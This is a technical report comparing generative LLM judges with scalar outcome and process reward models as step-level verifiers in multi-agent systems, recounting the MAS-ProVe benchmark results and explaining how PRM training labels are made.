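# Generative judges and scalar reward models as verifiers of intermediate steps in multi-agent systems

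## What is a verifier of intermediate steps, and what kinds are there?

A verifier is a model that checks another model's work. Here the work comes from a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents, each with its own role and context, complete one task together. One agent might plan the task, another search the web, another write code and another check the result. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, made up of the agents' outputs and messages, their tool calls and what the tools returned. A step is a single output or action by one agent, and a partial trajectory is the record up to some step, before anyone knows the final answer.

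Verifiers of intermediate steps assess partial trajectories. Some are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Others are reward models, which are trained to return a number. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in the same six multi-agent systems, and the judges usually chose better. There are several possible reasons for this, and telling them apart requires attention to each kind of model's inputs, computation and outputs.

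The size of a step varies between studies. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied single models solving mathematics problems and split each solution at its blank lines, so a step was roughly a paragraph. In a multi-agent system, a step is usually bigger because it covers everything one agent contributes in its turn.

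### Why check before the run ends

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) uses a ticket-sales problem to show four agents passing work along. In an adapted version, a group buys 14 tickets for $56 in total. Adult tickets cost $5 and child tickets cost $3. How much more did the group spend on adult tickets than on child tickets?

The first agent extracts these facts. The next sets up two equations, a + c = 14 and 5a + 3c = 56. A third agent, the calculator, solves them and finds seven tickets of each kind. It then subtracts the $21 spent on child tickets from the $35 spent on adult tickets. The last agent checks the work and gives the answer, $14.

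Now suppose the system samples two versions of the calculator's step. Candidate A ends with 35 − 21 = 14. Candidate B is identical except that its last line is 35 − 21 = 15.

If B goes forward, the outcome depends on the checker. In a longer system, five more agents might build on the wrong figure before it reaches the checker, making the error much harder to find. Venkataramani and colleagues' main argument for verifying each agent's output separately is that it can catch an error before it corrupts what other agents do. They also note that it adds considerable overhead.

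The other reason is to guide search. A system that samples several candidates at each step has to decide which ones get more computing time, and Yazdani and colleagues point out that without scores for unfinished runs it may keep extending dead ends. With three candidates at each of four steps, following every branch to the end takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agent calls, while keeping only the best candidate at each step takes 12, plus the verifier's own calls.

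Venkataramani and colleagues used the procedure that needs less compute, with three candidates at a time. Its weakness is that the verifier cannot return to a candidate it has rejected, and a verifier that tends to prefer wrong candidates will do worse than picking at random.

### Reward models: one number for a run, or one for each step

An outcome reward model takes in a task and a complete response and returns a single number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write this as r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem and τ is the full chain of reasoning. Developers usually build one by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a number. Depending on the training data, that number may represent the chance that the final answer is right or how much people would like the response.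 Because the model outputs only a number and writes no text, it is a scalar reward model.

Strictly, an outcome model assigns no score to candidates A and B until the checker has finished with them. Yazdani and colleagues define theirs only on completed transcripts. If the checker repairs the slip, both runs end in $14, and the model may well score them about the same.

In practice, people also apply outcome models to unfinished work. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes this for tasks such as general question answering, where it is unclear what counts as a step, and treats the result as an approximation. Venkataramani and colleagues did the same in *MAS-ProVe*, where they used a "reward model" to choose between intermediate steps. It is a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, from a series that *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists among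 outcome reward models. Such a model also gives a score for the calculator's half-finished work, but how meaningful that score is depends on how closely a good partial run resembles a good complete one.

A process reward model (PRM) is a reward model trained to score intermediate steps. It takes the problem, the steps so far and the latest step, and outputs a score for the latest step. Zhang and colleagues built theirs much like an outcome model, with two small layers in place of the language layer, but trained it on the score at the end of every step. So in the ticket problem, a PRM can score the calculator's work before the checker starts.

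What is the number supposed to measure? In the account that Yazdani and colleagues give, it estimates the value of a partial trajectory:

V(s) = E[R | s]

Here s is the state of the run, meaning the question, the messages so far and which agent acts next. R is the final reward, +1 if the run ends in the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. E is the expected value, an average over all the ways the agents might continue from s, so the value is a forecast of R.

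Suppose the checker reaches the right answer 95% of the time when given candidate A. The value after A, which is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the checker catches the arithmetic error in candidate B 70% of the time, the value after B is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. A perfect PRM would score A higher, but it would still give B a positive score, because a run containing the error is more likely than not to end in the right answer.

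The values also depend on which agent acts next. With a checker that never catches an error, the value after B drops to −1, even though B is unchanged. With a checker that catches 95% of errors, the value after B rises to 0.9, and the two candidates are equally good.

Researchers disagree about whether a process reward model (PRM) should judge the current step or forecast eventual success. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct, and that a model which predicts eventual success is a value model instead. Venkataramani and colleagues take the forecasting view, defining PRMs by the likelihood of reaching a correct outcome. Liu and colleagues find that both definitions appear in the literature, and that which one applies often depends on how the developers made their training labels.

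The two views can lead to very different verdicts on the same step. Imagine a candidate C, in which the calculator misreads the question as asking how much extra money the higher adult price brought in. Seven adult tickets at $2 extra each comes to $14, which is the right number only because the group happened to buy equal numbers of each ticket. A forecast of success should rate C about as highly as A, but a strict check of the reasoning should reject C. Yazdani and colleagues give an example with different ticket sales, where the same confusion leads to a wrong answer. One run finds the correct ticket counts but then reports $550 instead of the requested quantity, $410.

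### Learning from pairs

For picking between candidates, a model needs to get their order right more than it needs an exact forecast. The Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons, trains for order directly. Each training example is a pair, a better step s⁺ and a worse step s⁻, and the loss for that pair is

−log σ(V(s⁺) − V(s⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

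The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that s⁺ is the better one. When the model scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.5, the probability is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of better steps relative to worse ones. Developers of outcome reward models use the same formula on pairs of complete responses.

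The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 5.9 and 5.4 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues note that this kind of training constrains relative scores but not absolute ones. Although V(s) has an exact definition, the output of a model trained on pairs therefore need not be an expected reward, and it is safest to treat the scores as a ranking. Yazdani and colleagues form their pairs from alternative next steps after the same partial trajectory, which matches the choice the model has to make during a search.

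### Judges

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in generated text. Its input consists of instructions, the task, some or all of the trajectory, and one or more candidates. A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's text.

Venkataramani and colleagues gave their general-purpose judge fairly typical instructions. The judge must write an explanation, then rank the candidates by correctness, reasoning quality and completeness, listing their numbers from best to worst. One criterion is the correctness of the final answer, which is slightly odd because an intermediate step may not contain one.

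Given the calculator's two candidates, a judge might write that both solve the equations properly, recompute 35 − 21, and rank A above B because B's last line is wrong. A scalar model must detect the same error without writing anything. But a judge may also repeat the error or justify it in fluent prose, so a written explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

Judges need no special training, but some, called trained judges, are language models trained further for evaluation. One example is FARE-20B, which its developers built on an open model from OpenAI. *MAS-ProVe* includes it alongside general-purpose judges. A generative process reward model is similar, and its developers train it to write out a check of the steps before giving a verdict. Some of these systems also run code as part of the check.

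Some generative models also return a number, which blurs the boundary with scalar models. Liu and colleagues describe models that write out their reasoning and then use the probability of the word "Yes" as their score. This report counts them as generative because of that reasoning. Writing it out takes extra compute. Liu and colleagues rate generative models as easier to interpret than scalar ones but more computationally demanding.

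A judge can work at any stage of a run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses one general framework to choose among sampled actions at each step of agent tasks and among finished answers in coding and mathematics, and it raised success rates in both roles. Judges can also assess an unfinished run without completing it. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment* recommends this for conversations with real users, where trying out many continuations would be costly, but warns that the labels will be noisier.

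### Scoring each candidate alone, or ranking them together

A scalar reward model normally scores each candidate separately, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the model compares two candidates and picks one, and some judges rank three or more at once. A judge can score candidates separately or compare them, depending on its instructions. In *MAS-ProVe*, the judge evaluated all three candidates together while the reward models scored them one at a time, so the two kinds of verifier differed in how they evaluated candidates as well as in whether they wrote anything.

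Seeing candidates together might help the judge find where they disagree. A and B match until the last line, where A gives 14 and B gives 15, so the judge can identify which subtraction to redo. A model that sees only B has to pick out the 15 without another answer to compare it to.

On the other hand, a ranking only shows which candidate is best, so the judge will put one first even if they all contain the slip. Scoring each candidate separately makes it possible to reject them all and sample again when none scores above a threshold. If the scorer was trained on pairs, though, someone would have to determine that threshold separately, because the loss doesn't fix it.

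These methods also differ in how many calls they need. Scoring eight candidates separately takes eight calls, and comparing every possible pair takes 28. Ranking them in one prompt takes a single call, but the prompt gets long, and the order of the candidates may affect the result. FARE-20B is instructed to ignore that order, which suggests this was a concern. *Agent-as-a-Coach* points out that a judge called separately for each evaluation has no memory of earlier scores, so it cannot detect whether its standards are drifting over a long series.

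### Choosing, labelling and explaining

People use verifiers for different jobs, and a verifier can be good at one of them and poor at another.

Choosing a continuation is the least demanding use in one respect, because the verifier only has to rank a good candidate first. Whether candidate A outscores candidate B by 0.5 or by 0.01 doesn't matter, and if two steps are equally sound, either can rank first.

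Labelling steps as right or wrong needs an absolute standard. Step B is wrong whatever the alternatives are and whatever the checker does later. The earlier illustrative values, 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, work well for choosing between the steps, but using them as labels with a threshold of zero would mark both steps as correct.

Zhang and colleagues observed this difference when they trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model picked one of eight finished solutions to a mathematics problem (best-of-N with N = 8). In the second, a benchmark called ProcessBench, the model had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

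Monte Carlo labels come from sampling continuations and counting how many end correctly. On best-of-8, the model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the model trained on labels from a language-model judge and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, where their F1 scores were 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5, respectively.

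The best-of-8 scores are weak evidence, because only one percentage point separates the three models and a simple majority vote among the eight solutions did better than any of them, at 66.2%. A fourth model, trained on an older public set of Monte Carlo labels, came last on both tests. But the 16-point gap on ProcessBench is large, and it almost disappeared on best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that models often reach correct answers by flawed reasoning, as candidate C does, and best-of-N gives full credit for picking such a solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also treats the two abilities as separate and recommends reporting step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy.

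Failure attribution means explaining a failure after the run is over. The verifier has the whole trajectory and usually the information that the answer was wrong. It must identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. Finding a wrong step is only part of this task, because more than one step may be responsible. Suppose candidate B went forward, the checker let it pass, and the system answered $15. The calculator made the first error, but the checker was there to catch that kind of error, and the run would have succeeded if it had.

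The value function doesn't determine which agent caused the failure. Suppose the calculator makes this slip one time in ten and otherwise produces A. Then the value before its turn is 0.85 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4). It falls by 0.45 to 0.4 with the slip, then by 1.4 to −1 when the checker approves the result. The calculator is the cause if we blame the first mistake, but the checker is the cause if we blame the largest drop in value. A judge could give a plausible reason for naming either one, so measuring its accuracy requires deciding beforehand what counts as the cause.

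## Which did better at steering the same multi-agent systems?

Choosing a continuation is the only verifier job with a head-to-head test. Venkataramani and colleagues ran the same six multi-agent systems with three verifiers: a prompted judge, an outcome reward model and a process reward model (PRM). The systems scored highest with the judge in 24 of 36 comparisons, with the outcome reward model in the other 12, and never with the PRM. Most of the margins are small, and many are no bigger than the differences between repeated runs of the same set-up.

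### The systems, the tests and the procedure

The agents in all six systems run on GPT-5-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. The systems differ in how the agents are arranged and who decides on the arrangement.

Three systems each use a single arrangement for every question. In Debate, two agents answer the question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The system then picks one of the final answers at random. AFlow and ADAS use practice questions to search for a good arrangement beforehand. AFlow builds a workflow from standard operations, such as generating an answer, reviewing it or running a program. In ADAS, a model writes the arrangement as code.

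The other three systems adapt to the question. DyLAN has four agents and four rounds, and can change which agents exchange messages. MaAS selects an architecture for each question, and MAS-Zero has a model design a new system each time, without any practice questions. An average run takes 4.4 steps in DyLAN and 21.6 in MAS-Zero, so a verifier has far more chances to help or do damage in MAS-Zero.

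The tests are AIME24 and AIME25 (the 2024 and 2025 editions of a hard American school mathematics exam) and 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Each exam has 30 questions, but AFlow, ADAS and MaAS need a fifth for practice, which leaves 24. The GAIA questions ask for specific information, and 93 of the 103 require a tool, so the agents can search the web.

At each decision point, the verifier receives three candidates and the full history of the run, and picks the candidate that goes forward. At agent level, every call to an agent is a decision point. At iteration level, the system samples a whole round or pass three times and the verifier picks one. In AFlow, a pass covers the entire workflow, so the verifier chooses among three finished runs, each with a final answer.

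The judge is GPT-5-mini itself. The outcome reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the process reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Zhang and colleagues' work on mathematical reasoning. Venkataramani and colleagues ran each of the 36 settings (six systems, two levels and three tests) three times.

### The count

A recount of the published results matches the total Venkataramani and colleagues report for the judge. The table also shows how often each verifier improved on the unverified system, and the average score on each test, with every system and level weighted equally.

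| Verifier | Highest score | Beat no verifier | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.3 | 55.9 | 18.8 |
| Judge | 24 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 72.4 | 57.9 | 22.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 12 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 69.3 | 55.1 | 20.7 |
| PRM | 0 of 36 | 16 of 36 | 66.8 | 52.2 | 17.5 |

The judge won eight times on each test, for 24 wins in total. Across all 36 settings, the judge raised the average score by 4.1 percentage points over no verification, while the outcome reward model raised it by 1.4.

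The PRM lowered it by 1.5. An unverified system uses the first continuation it samples, which on average is as good as picking one of three at random, so the PRM's choices were, if anything, slightly worse than random. The PRM beat the judge in only three settings: MaAS on AIME24 at both levels, and Debate on AIME25 at iteration level. It lost to the outcome reward model in 28 settings and tied in one.

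That last comparison is a little surprising, because the PRM is the only one of the three built specifically to score intermediate steps, and two of the three tests are in mathematics, the subject it was built for.

### How much of this is noise?

One extra correct answer in one of the three runs moves the average by 1.1 points on a 30-question exam and by 1.4 points on the 24-question version. Two of the judge's 24 wins, both with AFlow at agent level, are by 0.17 and 0.01 points, so they are effectively ties.

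Other gaps are more substantial. With DyLAN on AIME24 at agent level, the judge averaged 85.6% and the outcome reward model 76.7%, or 77 correct answers against 69 over three runs of 30 questions. The judge's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while the reward model got the same score each time. With ADAS on the same exam at iteration level, the judge led by 4.2 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 15 points.

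As a rough test, a difference is clear if the gap between two averages is larger than their standard deviations added together. By that standard, the judge clearly beat the outcome reward model in 10 settings and clearly lost in 2, with no clear difference in the other 24. Against the PRM, it had 15 clear wins and no clear losses. Compared with no verification, it had 11 clear improvements, one of which barely met the standard, and 2 clear losses: MAS-Zero on AIME25 and DyLAN on GAIA, both at iteration level.

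A proper significance test would need the results for each question. A rougher check is to treat the 36 settings as coin flips. If the judge and the outcome reward model were equally good, a split of 24 to 12 or wider would still occur about 6.5% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the settings share questions and systems, so they aren't independent. Running the same 30 questions three times also doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different 30.

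There is therefore quite strong evidence that this judge beat this PRM, and weaker evidence that it beat the outcome reward model. The judge more likely than not beat the outcome reward model too, because the clear cases favored it by a wide margin.

### Why the gaps would be small anyway

Even a perfect verifier can only gain so much by choosing among three candidates. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, give a condition for when picking from several sampled actions helps a single agent, and the idea carries over to a system of several. They use the quantity

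A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the current state, and Q(s, a) is the value after action a. The advantage A is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better that action is than the agent's typical one. Choosing between candidates does no harm if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero over the states the system reaches. The verifier can therefore choose worse-than-typical actions in some states, as long as better choices in other states offset them.

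The ticket problem shows how small the gain from steering may be. With a calculator that makes a mistake one time in ten, the value before its turn was 0.85, so the sound candidate A has an advantage of 0.05 and the faulty candidate B an advantage of −0.45. Picking one of the calculator's outputs at random gives an average advantage of zero.

With three samples, all three contain the slip only one time in a thousand, so a perfect verifier can almost always choose an A. This raises the value from 0.85 to 0.8995 and the share of correct answers from 92.5% to about 95%, a gain of less than one question on a 30-question exam. The gain is bigger when agents err more often and nobody downstream catches the error, but it disappears when nearly all the candidates are wrong.

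### Where the reward models came out ahead

The judge's lead varied a good deal by system. The judge came first in five of six settings with AFlow and with MAS-Zero, four of six with Debate and with MaAS, and only three of six with ADAS and with DyLAN.

Some of the exceptions were consistent across tests or levels. The outcome reward model beat the judge on all three tests with ADAS at agent level, by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. It also beat the judge on AIME25 with DyLAN at both levels, by 2.2 points each time. The judge's largest losses were on AIME24 at iteration level, where the outcome reward model beat it by 8.9 points with MaAS and by 8.4 with Debate. Both reward models beat the judge on AIME24 with MaAS at both levels.

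The most interesting exception is an extra experiment with MAS-Zero. In the main study, Venkataramani and colleagues let it revise its design only once, to save computing time, and removed the standard building blocks it would normally fall back on, which made it very weak. Without a verifier, it scored 37.8% on AIME24 and 35.6% on AIME25, while GPT-5-mini, the model its agents use, averaged 58.3% and 42.0% alone. Five of the judge's 11 clear improvements over no verification come from this system.

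With five iterations instead of one, the results at iteration level looked like this:

| MAS-Zero, five iterations | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 44.5 | 40.9 | 11.9 |
| Judge | 58.3 | 44.4 | 23.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 51.7 | 50.0 | 29.5 |
| PRM | 46.7 | 48.3 | 11.6 |

The judge still scored highest on AIME24. But both reward models beat it on AIME25, and the outcome reward model beat it by 6.3 points on GAIA, even though the judge had led on both tests with a single iteration. Every verified score except the PRM's on GAIA is higher than the corresponding unverified score. Venkataramani and colleagues take this as a sign that verification helps more consistently when the system has longer to work.

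The reversal on AIME25 is well within the noise, because the judge's standard deviation there is 8.4 points. The reversal on GAIA is just large enough to pass the rough test above. These numbers may also come from fewer runs than the main results, since averages of 58.3, 51.7 and 48.3 are possible with two runs of 30 questions but not with three. These results aren't enough to conclude that reward models overtake judges in longer runs, but the main study doesn't rule it out, because it tested MAS-Zero only in its shortest form.

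### Checking every agent or every round

Checking whole rounds (iteration level) takes less compute than checking every agent's output (agent level) and gives the verifier more information, but neither level was better overall. In 18 comparisons of the two levels on the same system and test, the judge did better at agent level in nine and at iteration level in nine. The outcome reward model split the same way, while the PRM did better at agent level in 12.

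Venkataramani and colleagues argue that individual systems nevertheless do clearly better with either agent-level or iteration-level verification. Their results support this fairly well for AFlow, which scored higher with agent-level verification in seven of nine comparisons across the three verifiers. The results don't support their claim that Debate benefits more from iteration-level verification, especially with the judge. With the judge, Debate scored about 8 and 10 points higher at agent level on the two exams, and did better at iteration level only on GAIA, by 2.4 points.

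They advise matching the level to the system. That is reasonable, but with differences this noisy, someone building a system would have to test both levels on their own tasks to find out which is better.

### Other models as the judge

In a second experiment, checking stayed at agent level and only the judge changed. GPT-4o-mini is an older, weaker general-purpose model. FARE-20B is the trained judge described earlier, and two of its developers, Austin Xu and Shafiq Joty, also co-wrote *MAS-ProVe*. The table shows average scores across the six systems, with the reward models' agent-level scores for comparison.

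| Verifier, agent level | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | GAIA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 55.9 | 18.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 57.1 | 21.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.1 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 51.8 |
| FARE-20B | 74.9 | 60.5 | 22.5 | 52.6 |
| Outcome reward model | 70.2 | 54.5 | 21.5 | 48.8 |
| PRM | 67.5 | 51.7 | 18.6 | 45.9 |

FARE-20B beat GPT-5-mini in 12 of 18 settings, though its average lead was under a point. It outscored the outcome reward model in 15 of the 18, while GPT-5-mini did so in 11. Training for evaluation may have made FARE-20B a somewhat more dependable judge, but such a small lead over GPT-5-mini is weak evidence for that.

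As a judge, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-4o-mini in 11 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 5. Its average lead of 1.9 points comes entirely from Debate and MAS-Zero. GPT-4o-mini led by 0.4 points across the other four systems. Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that judging a trajectory takes less ability than producing one, so cheap models could supervise more capable ones. They say the gap between the two models is much smaller when judging than when solving problems, but they give no solving score for GPT-4o-mini.

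One would also expect the procedure to produce a small gap. When all three candidates are right, or all three are wrong, a good judge and a poor one get the same result, so differences in their ability shrink in the final score. It makes more sense to compare how much each judge improved on no verification. GPT-4o-mini raised the average by 2.9 points and GPT-5-mini by 4.9, so the weaker judge delivered about 60% of the stronger one's benefit. That would be a good trade-off for some uses, but it doesn't make the two judges interchangeable.

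The contrast between judges and reward models looks less sharp in the same table. GPT-4o-mini's average is only 1.2 points above the outcome reward model's, and the two are level on GAIA. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in 13 of 18 settings, but four of those leads are smaller than 0.6 points.

### Steadier answers to solvable problems

To find out where the gains came from, Venkataramani and colleagues sorted the exam questions by difficulty. They had GPT-5-mini attempt each question 30 times on its own. Questions it got right more than 20 times count as easy, 11 to 20 times as medium, and 10 times or fewer as hard. AIME24 has 13 easy, 9 medium and 8 hard questions, and AIME25 has 10 easy, 4 medium and 16 hard.

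They then compared how many times out of three each system solved each question with and without a judge. Pass rates rose only slightly in all three groups. Consistency improved more clearly. With a judge, systems solved some questions every time that they had solved only once or twice without one, particularly when each system used its best combination of judge and settings.

Even the best combination rarely produced three successes on questions that a system had failed in all three unverified runs. More often the system solved them once or twice, or not at all. Venkataramani and colleagues call such questions fundamentally unsolvable for the system and argue that a verifier can't supply a correct line of reasoning that the agents never produce.

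The argument is sound, but three failures are too few to justify the label. A system that solves a question one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It will then succeed at least once in the next three attempts about half the time, even without a verifier. Some of the partial recoveries are probably this kind of luck. If so, true rescues are even rarer than they appear from the figures, which strengthens the main point.

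One of the GAIA questions printed in the study is an example of an unsolvable case. It asks which country's flag appears beside a certain article in a library's search engine. The answer is Guatemala, but the agents can't access the search engine. Of the three candidates sampled for the next step, one states that the answer can't be found, and the other two confidently name Switzerland, citing datasets that supposedly reproduce the question. None of the three gives the right answer, so the best a verifier could do is choose the first, which leaves open the possibility that a later step finds another route.

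Verifying intermediate steps sometimes achieved more than picking the best of three complete runs would. Venkataramani and colleagues calculated how many questions each unverified system solved at least once in three runs, which is the score a perfect verifier would get by choosing among those runs. With the best judge and settings, AFlow exceeded that score on AIME24, as did DyLAN on AIME25. This can happen because a good early choice changes what the later agents produce. However, they picked the best combination for each system after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect less. For example, DyLAN's best result came from changing how much of the history the judge saw.

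### The explanation that the study offers

Before seeing the results, Venkataramani and colleagues expected the judge to do best. As far as they know, nobody had trained any of the three verifiers on multi-agent trajectories, so all were being used outside the conditions they were made for. They reasoned that a general-purpose language model would handle unfamiliar conditions better than a reward model, and especially better than a PRM, which is usually trained on single models' solutions to problems with checkable answers.

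After the results came in, they attributed the gap to the reward models' training data, which specialises in mathematical steps or final outcomes. They argue that general-purpose judges can better interpret the mixed, unfamiliar material in a multi-agent run. In their slides for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, they repeat that this material is out of distribution for scalar reward models.

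They also mention a second idea, that flexible reasoning in natural language steers a system better than a "rigid" number does. This is separate from the problem of narrow training, because a scalar model trained on multi-agent runs would still output a number, and a judge with equally narrow training would still reason in natural language.

The study's one detailed example of a verdict gives some idea of what written reasoning can add. The problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025, which is 3⁴ × 5², has a least common multiple of 2025. The subset needs at least one of the 3 divisors divisible by 3⁴ and at least one of the 5 divisible by 5², and only 2025 itself belongs to both groups.

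None of the three candidates finishes the problem. Candidates 1 and 3 correctly count the subsets that meet each condition separately, and candidate 3 adds that the two conditions overlap. Candidate 2 treats them as independent and multiplies, which gives 7 × 31 × 2⁸ = 55,552 subsets, although only 32,768 exist. The judge works out the correct count for itself:

2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The judge solves the problem itself, simplifying 27,904/32,768 to 109/128, before ranking candidate 3 first and candidate 2 last. The study doesn't give the reward models' scores for the same three candidates, so we can't tell whether they would have ranked them differently.

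The study did not test either explanation separately. It includes no reward model trained on multi-agent trajectories. It also lacks a matching experiment where the same verifiers steer a single agent, which would show how much of the gap is specific to multi-agent systems. The judge and the reward models also differ in size and in whether they see the candidates together.

The scores give only weak evidence on whether unfamiliar subject matter was the PRM's main problem. If it was, the PRM should have come closer to the judge in mathematics than on GAIA's web searches. The gap was 5.6 points on AIME24, 5.7 on AIME25 and 5.4 on GAIA. GAIA scores are much lower overall, so 5.4 points is a larger share of the total there, and subject matter may still have played some part. But the PRM also did 3.7 points worse than no verifier on AIME25, which is hard to explain by subject matter. The format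 of a multi-agent run could still be the cause.

The results for AFlow at iteration level don't fit very well with the idea that outcome reward models fail simply because they see unfinished work. At this level the candidates are finished runs with final answers, which outcome reward models are designed to score. Yet AFlow scored 52.7% on AIME24 with an outcome reward model as verifier, compared with 65.7% without a verifier, and 54.2% compared with 59.7% on AIME25. On GAIA, the same model raised the score from 11.5% to 21.6%. The standard deviation on AIME24 is over 10 points, so the loss there may be partly chance.

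### Later versions and related experiments

The findings in the ICML 2026 abstract are the same as those in the February preprint, and the slides end with many questions still open and "no decisive conclusions". As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on the same six systems.

The closest later comparison tested verifiers on choosing whole systems rather than steps. In *MAS-Loop*, Lin, Yang and Qin (2026) generated 16 multi-agent designs for each question and had different verifiers choose one based on descriptions of their agents, tools and connections, without seeing the designs run. One verifier was another 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, and three were large general-purpose models prompted as judges.

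On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the Skywork model's choices led to correct answers 55.0% of the time. The three judges scored 51.5%, 53.0% and 58.0%, so only one did better than Skywork. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder research test, all three judges did better, scoring between 14.3% and 15.5% against Skywork's 10.7%. These results broadly match the earlier one, which was also uneven. The comparison between the two kinds of verifier is unfair, though, because the judges were vastly larger, and the best of them has 2.4 trillion parameters.

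Results for step-by-step judging are more encouraging in experiments with single agents. Bhandari and colleagues had a general-purpose model choose each action of an agent working on long terminal tasks. Accuracy improved by 5–10%, and the agent became more consistent across repeated attempts, much as the multi-agent systems did on solvable problems. It also finished in fewer turns and spent less time repeating failed commands. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, success on two agent benchmarks rose steadily as the number of candidate actions per step increased from one to nine.

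These gains may look more reliable partly because Bhandari and colleagues sampled more candidates and used judges that were better at the tasks than the agents they supervised. They sampled four or eight candidates and found that sampling only two made almost no difference, so the three used in the multi-agent study may be close to the minimum. Their judges solved 82% and 88% of the tasks alone, while the agents solved 47% and 73%. In the main multi-agent comparison, GPT-5-mini judged its own work. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a scalar reward model, so their results support using judges but don't show that a reward model would have done worse.

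## What did each kind of verifier learn from?

Venkataramani and colleagues argue that the reward models did worse because their training was specialised. If so, a reward model trained on broad data should beat an otherwise similar one trained on narrow data, and the narrow one should do worst outside its own subject. However, the training sets vary a great deal, and some are much more specialised than others.

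### How a step gets its label

Developers train a PRM on solutions split into steps, with a label on each step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, an early public set. They had people follow detailed instructions to label the steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labeling is expensive, and people still make mistakes. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 80% of the PRM800K labels are accurate.

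Math-Shepherd, a dataset from later the same year, replaced the annotators' labels with Monte Carlo labels, which depend on how many sampled completions reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and tried two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the answer, and a hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

In candidate B from the ticket problem, the calculator writes 35 − 21 = 15. Suppose the model that completes the solution corrects this error 70% of the time, and six of its eight completions reach the right answer, $14. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1, so the training set records a false subtraction as a correct step.

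Faulty steps often pass this way. B gets a hard label of 0 only if all eight completions fail, and the chance of that is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. Even if only one completion in ten recovers from an error, the faulty step still passes 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Candidate C, which gets $14 by misreading the question, would do at least as well as B because it already contains the right number.

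The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is sound but the model finishes the problem correctly from there only one time in twenty, all eight completions fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a 0. Soft labels avoid the sharp cut-off, but eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for accepting a step, up to seven successes out of eight. Requiring more than one success would catch more slips like B, but the resulting PRMs got worse at both picking solutions and finding errors as the threshold rose. This is probably because a stricter rule also rejects more sound steps on hard problems.

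Both kinds of noise show up in the trained models. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. On olympiad problems, a PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels accepted 41.3% of the solutions with no wrong steps, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels.

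### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM in *MAS-ProVe*, learned from filtered Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues took about 500,000 mathematics problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from their own Qwen mathematics models, and gave every step a hard Monte Carlo label. They then had a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the same solutions step by step, and kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on where the error was.

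In a trial with 860,000 solutions, about 40% were kept, and a PRM trained on those did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The finished 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 73.5, 17 points above the model trained on PRM800K. It found the error in 53.9% of the solutions that had correct answers but wrong steps.

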